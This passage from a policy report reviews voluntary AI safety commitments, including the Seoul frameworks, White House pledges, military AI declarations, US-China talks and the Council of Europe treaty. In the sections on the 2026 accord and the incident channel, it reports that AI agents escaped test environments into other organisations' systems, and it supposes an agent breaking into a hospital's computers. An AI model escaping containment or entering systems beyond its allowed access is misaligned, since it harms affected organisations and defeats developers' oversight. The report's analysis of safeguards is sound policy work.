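More companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update that added organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps track of what they published. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework and six had not. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had produced something narrower: IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. These are the 20 companies sorted by where they are based:

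| Based in | Published a framework | Did not, or only in part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| Elsewhere | Cohere, G42, Naver | 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine of the 11 American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Judged by publication, then, the pledge worked best in the United States, whose government had the least need of diplomacy to reach the companies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) confirms that none of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, published the framework it had promised. This is particularly disappointing because China's government had signed neither of the Seoul governmental texts, and company pledges looked like a way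 around that.

The American figure may overstate the effect of the pledge, since some companies had published such policies before the Seoul summit. But *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with frameworks in September 2024, four months after the summit, and the number then tripled in about 15 months. The Seoul deadline is the most obvious reason, especially for companies like Amazon and Nvidia that had not published a framework before. Other pressures were also growing, including new laws in Europe and California, so the increase cannot be credited to the pledge alone.

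### Grading the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the first thorough attempt to check whether the 16 White House signatories had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the commitments. For every company and indicator, they looked for evidence in documents the company published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

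| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score, all companies | 53% |
| Highest score (OpenAI) | 83%, or 25 of 30 indicators |
| Lowest score (Apple) | 13%, or 4 of 30 |
| Average on marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Average on rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Average on securing model weights | 17% |
| Companies that tested for every danger on the White House list | 2 of 16 |
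| Companies that shared non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |

The 53% average overstates the companies' work on catastrophic risk. The score for marking AI-generated content is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models, and so had nothing to mark, received full credit. Without the four indicators on that subject, the average is about 47%. That figure still includes scores for protecting children and training workers, which have little to do with biological weapons.

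Companies scored far lower on the items closest to catastrophic risk. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, yet 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on securing weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed dangers.

The same two companies were the only ones to earn the mark for sharing information with the government, through their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The commitment also covered sharing with other companies, and nine of the 16 earned the mark for that. But the researchers found clear evidence of sharing with the government only where it had set up an institute and negotiated access. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the same institute. The researchers gave them credit for joining a forum,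 but not for sharing information in it, because they found no evidence that any of them had.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document, so the company may still have acted. The companies had promised to publish only some of what the study measured, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against thieves. The 17% for weight security is therefore probably too low, perhaps by a lot. But it is unlikely that all 11 companies had strong security and kept quiet about it, since others described some of theirs without giving much away.

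The scores also do not measure what the commitments changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They doubt that its longer time under the pledge explains the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but any company selling a model would want to do that anyway. Nobody collected data on what each company was doing in June 2023, which would be needed to measure the effect of a pledge.

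Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments more than the companies. The White House created no mechanism to monitor them, gave the public no way to follow progress, and did not say what would fulfill vague commitments such as "empowering trust and safety teams". The researchers recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show completion, fit each company's business, and require a public report, for instance after six months. Requiring a report would have taken the administration little effort in July 2023, when companies were eager to be seen at the White House.

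### What a safety framework commits a company to

The Seoul frameworks are a different kind of evidence because they contain promises about the future. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 weighted criteria. These cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises itself to make decisions about them. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

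These are low marks against a demanding standard. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took their criteria from an earlier paper, led by one of them, that adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledge that AI companies have had far less time to develop such practices. They assessed only the companies' frameworks, and a company's engineers may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. They also checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

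A fairer comparison is with what other companies had already agreed to. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between best and typical practice was widest on governance, which a company can improve by deciding who can overrule whom, without any scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

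The findings on thresholds matter most for the Seoul pledge. The companies agreed in Seoul that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. An outsider cannot tell when a company has crossed a threshold described this way, so the promise not to deploy a model above the threshold depends almost entirely on the company's own judgement.

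The companies' plans for handling a loss of control were also weak. They tended to describe research they might do rather than safeguards they would use, which may reflect the state of the science as much as a lack of will. More worryingly, most used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over major decisions such as pausing development. Several measured their risks relative to competitors, so if standards fell across the industry, they could all still be following their own rules.

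Some companies had already weakened their frameworks, often without explaining why. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had the highest score in the study, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers of that November statement cited the decision against the company. The Seoul pledge contains no exception for what rivals do, a loophole that Miotti had objected to in companies' policies in 2023. There is a real argument for such an exception, because if one careful developer stops and its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer.

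It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke the pledge it made at Seoul. By no longer promising to stop unilaterally, it has moved away from its promise "not to develop or deploy", but the same text let companies change their approach as the science developed. If the pledge had been binding, a court or treaty body might have had to decide which provision mattered more. Because it was voluntary, neither Anthropic nor its critics have to accept the other's reading.

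### From pledge to law

The frameworks have since gained some legal force, though not from the US federal government. Stelling and colleagues describe two laws that refer to them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers both the models they release and those they use internally, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. In the European Union, developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

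This is the best result defenders of the pledges can cite. Companies first wrote frameworks voluntarily, the Seoul summit made them an international expectation, and legislators then had a practice to build on. The ozone regime similarly moved from a soft agreement to a stricter one, but here a state legislature and the EU took the second step, rather than the governments that met in Seoul.

However, enforcing a company's own promises gives it a reason to keep them vague, unless regulators also insist on precise frameworks, as the European criteria may allow them to do. A developer can be fined for breaking a promise such as "we will not release a model that doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen", but it could hardly break "we will consider appropriate measures". Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation under the California law.

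### A new accord with familiar terms

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 commitments and the Seoul pledge, did not sign the accord.

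The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the accord's four parts at length. Companies should have "robust internal controls" to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

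*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's clause on hacking with recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had gone beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. In 2023 companies promised to look for dangerous abilities in models they planned to release. By 2026 models were causing problems before release, so the accord covers training as well as deployment.

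| | White House commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 companies, and Apple in 2024 | Six companies and the president |
| Dangers listed | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, self-replication, control of physical systems, societal risks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, models that enter systems in unintended ways |
| When companies look for them | Around major public releases | During training and deployment |
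| Role of outsiders | Experts help to test models | An auditor or evaluator checks that the company's controls work |
| Dates | None beyond starting immediately | None at first; December 2026 and January 2027 added later |
| Future law | Commitments apply until regulation covers the same issues | "Over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It refers directly to alignment, which the earlier list of dangers covered only through self-replication. Its outside auditors and board committees also address the weakness in governance that Stelling and colleagues found in the Seoul frameworks. But the accord drops radiological weapons and self-replication from the list, along with bias and the other near-term harms.

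Neither White House text has a rule like Seoul's for when a company must stop. Under the accord, a board must ensure that the company deals with any problems, but no level of risk obliges the company to hold a model back. All six companies accepted such an obligation when they signed the Seoul commitments (Nvidia signed only after the summit), and all six have published frameworks, so on paper the stricter promise still applies to them. None of the accord's four parts mentions that promise. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, with no requirement to show them to the government or the public.

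Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he predicted the companies would be "policing each other", and that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the accord's terms "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

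Critics objected to the whole approach. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The article also notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. It is therefore hard to know what this pledge changes, a problem that also limited the study of the 2023 commitments.

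The Trump administration did follow up, whereas the Biden White House had made no formal arrangement to do so. Its AI task force adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board committee is less firm. In The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says only that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January.

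These dates are among the easiest to check in any of the company pledges, but they concern appointments and procedures. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet its own deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, then release its next model before the auditor had examined anything.

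## Nuclear weapons, military AI and the talks with China

Only governments can make promises about their own armed forces, but most of the Biden administration's international AI texts avoided the subject, and the UN resolution and the Global Digital Compact explicitly excluded military matters. The two main exceptions were a declaration on military AI that the United States drafted and other countries endorsed, and a sentence about nuclear weapons that President Biden agreed with Xi Jinping, China's president, two months before leaving office. A nuclear war that began with a machine's error would be a catastrophe by any definition, so this part of the record deserves close attention even though it is short.

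### Ten measures for military AI

The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023, and issued a revised version that November. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) notes that the declaration is not legally binding, and that Vice President Harris announced the first 32 endorsing states on 1 November, the day she spoke in London about existential threats. The number had reached 47 by mid-November, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). By the following March, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

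The November version has ten measures. Armed forces should publish principles for military AI, review new systems for compliance with international law, and have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. Each system should have a well-defined purpose and be tested throughout its working life, and its makers should document how they built it and try to reduce unintended bias. People who develop or use the systems should take appropriate care, and operators should be trained well enough not to trust a machine's output too readily. Armed forces should also be able to detect unintended behaviour in a system and switch it off.

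These rules are sensible, and the last would help against a mild form of loss of control. But apart from the measure on senior officials, they vary little with how much harm a failure could cause. Most would apply equally to a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank and to a system that could start a war.

The declaration does better at committing governments themselves. The endorsing states declared that they "will" implement the measures and release appropriate information about how they do so, whereas at Bletchley governments mostly described what developers should do. Such promises by governments about their own conduct are rare in these agreements. However, AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) overstates the commitment by saying that the document "requires" and "mandates" things. Nobody can enforce the declaration, it sets no deadlines,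 and words like "appropriate" leave much to each army's discretion.

The declaration also committed the United States to little that the Pentagon was not already doing, so compliance required little change in behaviour. The Defense Department had updated its directive on autonomous weapons shortly before the launch in The Hague, and the declaration largely offered American practice to other countries as a model. That is a legitimate aim, since an army that has never thought about testing its AI systems might learn from one that has.

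The State Department followed up with a two-day meeting in March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 161 participants from 60 countries attended. The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. These groups can help governments compare methods, but they do not inspect members' weapons. A sceptic could therefore accept that the declaration was serious diplomacy on military AI and still find little in it about catastrophic risk.

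### The nuclear clause that disappeared

In the February version, the State Department addressed catastrophe directly by proposing that states keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November version omits this clause but keeps much of the rest, including the principle that armed forces should use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", as beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces it from the February text.

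The reason for the change is unclear. Most likely, the State Department wanted as many endorsers as possible, and very few of those 54 states have nuclear weapons. A government without them has nothing to implement under such a clause and may dislike signing a text on the proper way to launch a nuclear attack, particularly if it thinks nobody should have the weapons. But this is an inference from who signed, and an objection from one of America's nuclear-armed allies would have had the same result.

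A change in US policy is a much less likely explanation. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy, had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a matching statement that year. The Biden administration repeated the rule in its October 2024 instructions on the use of AI in national security. So the United States kept the policy for itself but stopped asking the declaration's other endorsers to adopt it.

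The omission still weakened the declaration, because the nuclear clause was its most important sentence and the only provision written for a danger that could kill millions of people within hours. If the State Department dropped the clause to attract more signatures, that may have been reasonable, because the countries that most needed to accept the nuclear rule were China and Russia, and neither was going to sign an American declaration on military AI. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, publicly invited both countries to make the same promise on nuclear weapons that the United States, Britain and France had made.

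### Geneva, May 2024

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, two weeks after China accepted the Bletchley text, they agreed to hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

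The two governments described the talks differently. According to the White House, each side explained how it approached AI safety and managed the risks, and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, meaning mainly the export controls that keep the most advanced chips out of China. They also said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, which would suit China because it has many allies in the General Assembly.

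The meeting produced no joint statement, no agreed list of dangers and no date for another round. American officials had said beforehand that they were not trying to negotiate anything, so the meeting did not fail by their own standard. It still achieved very little on the five questions. The two sides discussed risk, but neither took on an obligation, so there was no compliance to verify.

Such talks can still be worth having. Each government learned who was responsible for AI on the other side and what worried them. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) presented the later nuclear statement as "building on a candid and constructive dialogue on AI" and on each country's co-sponsorship of the other's UN resolution. Some of that is diplomatic courtesy, but Geneva was the only formal round of AI talks the two governments held while Biden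 was president, and they agreed on the nuclear statement six months later.

### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The White House reported their nuclear pledge in one sentence, which said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also affirmed the need to address AI risks and improve safety, and stressed that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". These statements are similar to the trustworthiness language in the other texts and much less definite than the nuclear pledge.

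The statement does well on the first of the five questions, since nuclear war is a catastrophic risk. On the second, it is in substance a political undertaking by two governments, because the two leaders were talking about their own weapons and only they could keep the promise. A strict reader would call it an endorsement, since "affirmed the need" is weaker than "will". The statement is specific enough that a violation would be easy to describe, such as a computer that could launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision. It has no date because it applies immediately and permanently.

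The promise is weak on verification. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to check whether an officer or a program gives the final order. An inspector would have to study the command systems that nuclear powers guard most closely, then confirm that nobody altered the software afterwards. Biden and Xi made no arrangements for either. As far as outsiders can tell, both countries have kept the promise, and the United States' own policy required it to do so anyway.

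The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) makes the best case for taking Lima seriously. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the Lima statement an important step on AI safety and the first of its kind between the two countries. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted that the commitment was new for China. The United States gave up nothing by repeating its own rule, and it got a rival with a growing arsenal to state the same one. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same commitment, so the promise does not rest on the American account alone. If a Chinese general proposes an automatic launch system, colleagues who oppose it can cite their president's commitment.

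Sullivan's own account supports the case against. In Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), he acknowledged that the agreement did not come from any concern that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI. He called human control a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start". Neither president had to cancel a programme or retrain officers. Delegating a nuclear launch to a machine would also give away the greatest power of a leader's office, so the two presidents promised not to do something they were already unlikely to do.

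A more technical objection, and the one that should worry people most, is that the Lima sentence covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons. The clause that the State Department dropped in 2023 also covered actions that inform such a decision, such as detecting an attack and judging its size. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If an AI system had done Petrov's job and passed the warning up with 99% confidence, a leader could have ordered a counterattack and started a war because of a computer's mistake. This would still have satisfied the Lima sentence, because a human would have controlled the decision.

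So the presidents ruled out the least likely way for AI to cause a nuclear war, but not the more likely ones. That may have been all they could agree on. China publishes very little about its command systems, and a promise about early warning would have invited questions about how those systems work.

Both arguments are strong, and they are compatible. The Lima promise was the most concrete one on catastrophic risk that the Biden administration obtained from another government, and it was largely symbolic. The joint tests of new models with Britain that autumn were more useful, but neither government had promised the other to carry them out before release. The ministers in Seoul made more ambitious plans than Biden and Xi did, but carried out none of them. Biden and Xi promised only what they were already doing, so their promise was easy to keep but did little to reduce the risk.

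### A dialogue and an alert channel

President Trump took up the AI talks with China in 2026 and expanded them. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", nearly the same words the Biden White House had used for its own talks. At the end of the visit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) listed what the two sides had agreed on.

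There were two results on AI. The governments set up a standing dialogue on its risks and benefits, and they agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are close but not identical:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
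| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term for AI, but the Chinese version of the agreement did not use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The difference in vocabulary is harmless, but it shows how easily one government can announce an agreement that the other describes differently, which became a larger problem in November.

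Commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison is useful up to a point, but it is much less obvious which AI incidents would justify a call. During the Cold War, both sides knew which events would, because a missile launch or a bomber off course is hard to mistake for anything else. Berkowitz observed that nobody had explained what kind of incident would be serious enough for the new channel, or what one side would have to tell the other.

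If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, China might reasonably take the intrusion for an attack by American intelligence. The break-ins that American developers disclosed in 2026 make such an intrusion plausible. A quick warning from Washington could prevent the misunderstanding, but the company might not notice the intrusion for days, or might notice and not tell the government. Officials might also hesitate to admit to a rival that an American model was out of control. An alert channel only helps get the message across. It leaves detecting the intrusion, reporting it to the government and deciding to send a warning to each country's own rules.

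The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that at the time of the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Days later, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. This is hard to reconcile with the dialogue he had just agreed to, but his officials kept preparing it.

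Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was the official most involved. He had concentrated on the incident channel in the talks before the summit, and on 10 November he gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and on keeping the technology subject to human judgement. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

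The Biden administration's agreements with China had never covered pre-release testing, and China was not a member of the network of AI safety institutes. If the exchange happened, it would bring together the two countries that build the most capable models. The two rivals would have to withhold their most sensitive findings, but they could compare testing methods without revealing anything dangerous.

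### Did the November talks happen?

On 10 November Bessent said that "we have begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and noted that the public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

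Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said that their meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the two governments may regard it as the promised exchange. If officials also held a separate session on AI in November, neither government appears to have publicised it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, identified the November date as the next step after the September summit. It was the agreement's only deadline, and whether the two sides met it depends on whether a conversation between presidents counts.

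On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip. He added that it would survive the two countries' competition over AI, but this was uncertain. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

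Bessent gave the agreement at least two different scopes in one interview. He first said it covered "any" military decision, then said, much more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone swarm that picks its own targets during a battle would violate the first version but might comply fully with the second, since a human had launched the operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in Lima, because a human can be involved in a decision just by pressing a button when the computer recommends it.

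The official Chinese report of the meeting, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, does not mention an agreement on military decisions. According to the report, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xi's remark is consistent with an agreement on military decisions, and he may well have said more in private, but a leader could also say the same about AI in general. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

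On the same day, Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, and the three issued a joint declaration. In the version published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI, which was a missed opportunity. The Lima sentence would have fitted after the one on nuclear war, and the Biden administration had sought Russia's agreement in 2024 without getting it. Perhaps nobody proposed including the sentence, or Putin refused.

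The declaration might not have added much force anyway. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) called it symbolic and noted that the nuclear dialogue had no timetable. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

### The two administrations side by side

| Subject | Biden | Trump, in 2026 |
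|---|---|---|
| Talks with China on AI | One round in Geneva, with no joint text | A standing dialogue, with no separate November session publicly confirmed |
| Nuclear weapons and AI | Human control over the decision to use them, in both governments' accounts | No mention of AI in the joint declaration with China and Russia |
| Other military uses of AI | "Prudent and responsible" development, agreed with China; ten measures agreed with other states | A human involved in military decisions, or in major operations, by Bessent's account |
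| Warning of AI incidents | No channel | A channel agreed, with no public rules for using it |
| Testing of advanced models | Joint tests with Britain, nothing with China | An exchange of methods with China expected |

The Trump administration has covered more subjects with China than the Biden administration did. The most valuable item is the incident channel, because it addresses accidents with the models themselves, which Biden and Xi mentioned only in general terms. Officials could also test the channel now by sending a message and timing the reply.

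The Biden administration's result is better documented. The Lima sentence has fixed wording and appeared in the White House's account on the day of the meeting, and China's summary repeated its substance. Most of what is known about the Shenzhen agreement comes from a television interview with one American official. If Bessent's broader version is accurate, the agreement includes the Lima promise, because launching a nuclear weapon is a military decision. The narrower version would also cover a nuclear strike, as a major operation, but governments normally write down such promises when they want others to rely on them.

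Neither president has obtained a way to check what China does, or offered China a way to check the United States. Trump had more opportunity to do so in 2026, since he met Xi three times by the end of November, while Biden's two most relevant meetings were a year apart. A fourth meeting was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the two leaders could publish an agreed text on military AI and name the officials who will answer the incident line.

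## Legal force and domestic backing

Almost nothing the Biden administration agreed with other governments on AI had legal force. The exception is a treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can join the Council's treaties. American officials took part in the negotiations as observers, and the United States signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) calls it the first binding international treaty on AI.

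The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have a way to complain. Each party must have an independent body oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining.

Article 16 comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It requires parties to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must be proportionate to the "severity and probability" of the risks and include testing before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium.

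These duties are binding but loose. The treaty repeatedly uses the phrase "adopt or maintain", so a government whose existing laws are good enough need not pass new ones. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) adds that guidance and other non-binding measures can count toward meeting the duties. On the three scales used by Abbott and colleagues, the treaty scores high on obligation and low on precision. It has some delegation, through reports and oversight bodies, but no court to settle disputes between parties.

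### Companies, security and research

American negotiators would accept binding rules only for governments' own use of AI and for companies acting on a government's behalf. Hoxtell, who drew on interviews about the negotiations, reports that they held this position from the beginning. They wanted the treaty to cover other companies only if a state opted in, while the EU wanted it to cover them unless a state opted out. According to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies.

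Industry lobbied for the same outcome. In its *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, urged Secretary of State Antony Blinken to reject binding standards for private industry and warned against handing regulatory authority to "an unelected European body". The letter probably changed little, since the negotiators already agreed with its main demand.

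The final text is a compromise. Every party must address the risks that private companies create, but it can either apply the treaty's rules to them or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which. The explanatory report allows those measures to be voluntary. The United States could therefore have tried to meet a binding duty by pointing to the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) objected that the lack of clarity could undermine the treaty's aim, because companies develop and deploy so much AI.

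The two sides reversed positions on national security. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, so that governments with poor human rights records could not join while exempting their security services. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU members had insisted on keeping national security out of the EU's AI Act. The Americans gave way, and no party has to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, though the text adds an understanding that such activities will respect international law. The treaty excludes national defence altogether.

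A third exemption matters more for catastrophic risk. The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore normally not cover a model able to design a pathogen until the developer made the model available to somebody. The treaty might cover the tests that AI agents broke out of in 2026, because an agent that gets into a stranger's computer can affect that person's rights.

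### Signed, but not ratified

None of these duties binds the United States yet, because it has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Ratification normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Under customary international law, a state that has only signed a treaty does not have to carry out its terms, but it should not defeat the treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join. Biden had less than five months left in office when the United States signed. Hoxtell considered ratification under President Trump "highly unlikely".

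The treaty, the first binding one on AI, takes effect at least three months after it has five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. The EU is not a member of the Council, so the treaty still needed all three member-state ratifications and did not yet bind anyone.

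The United States was still listed as a signatory in October. It had not declared how it would deal with companies, but a state can postpone that declaration until it ratifies. Norway declared on the day it signed that it would apply the treaty's rules to private companies.

### Binding or about catastrophe, but not both?

The treaty is a binding text but has little to do with catastrophic risk, which suggests a pattern in which the texts that named such risks bound no one. The treaty does not contain the words "catastrophic", "frontier" or "weapon". Its explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the drafters' inspirations, but the serious risks the report describes are discrimination, damage to democratic processes, and repression by governments. A party could use Article 16 against AI-designed pathogens, since a pandemic threatens the right to life, but it could also comply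 without considering them.

The pattern is weak evidence of what Washington wanted, though. It rests on a single treaty, and the Council of Europe chose human rights as the subject because that is its remit. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the treaty can be understood only in the context of the organisation that negotiated it. Hoxtell's timeline shows that an expert committee had outlined the main elements by December 2021, almost two years before Bletchley. The disputes Hoxtell describes were about companies, security and research. There is no sign that American officials removed catastrophic risk from the text or that anyone tried to include it.

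The second half of the pattern holds only for international texts, because Biden had issued a domestic executive order that was binding and partly addressed catastrophic risk.

### What developers had to report

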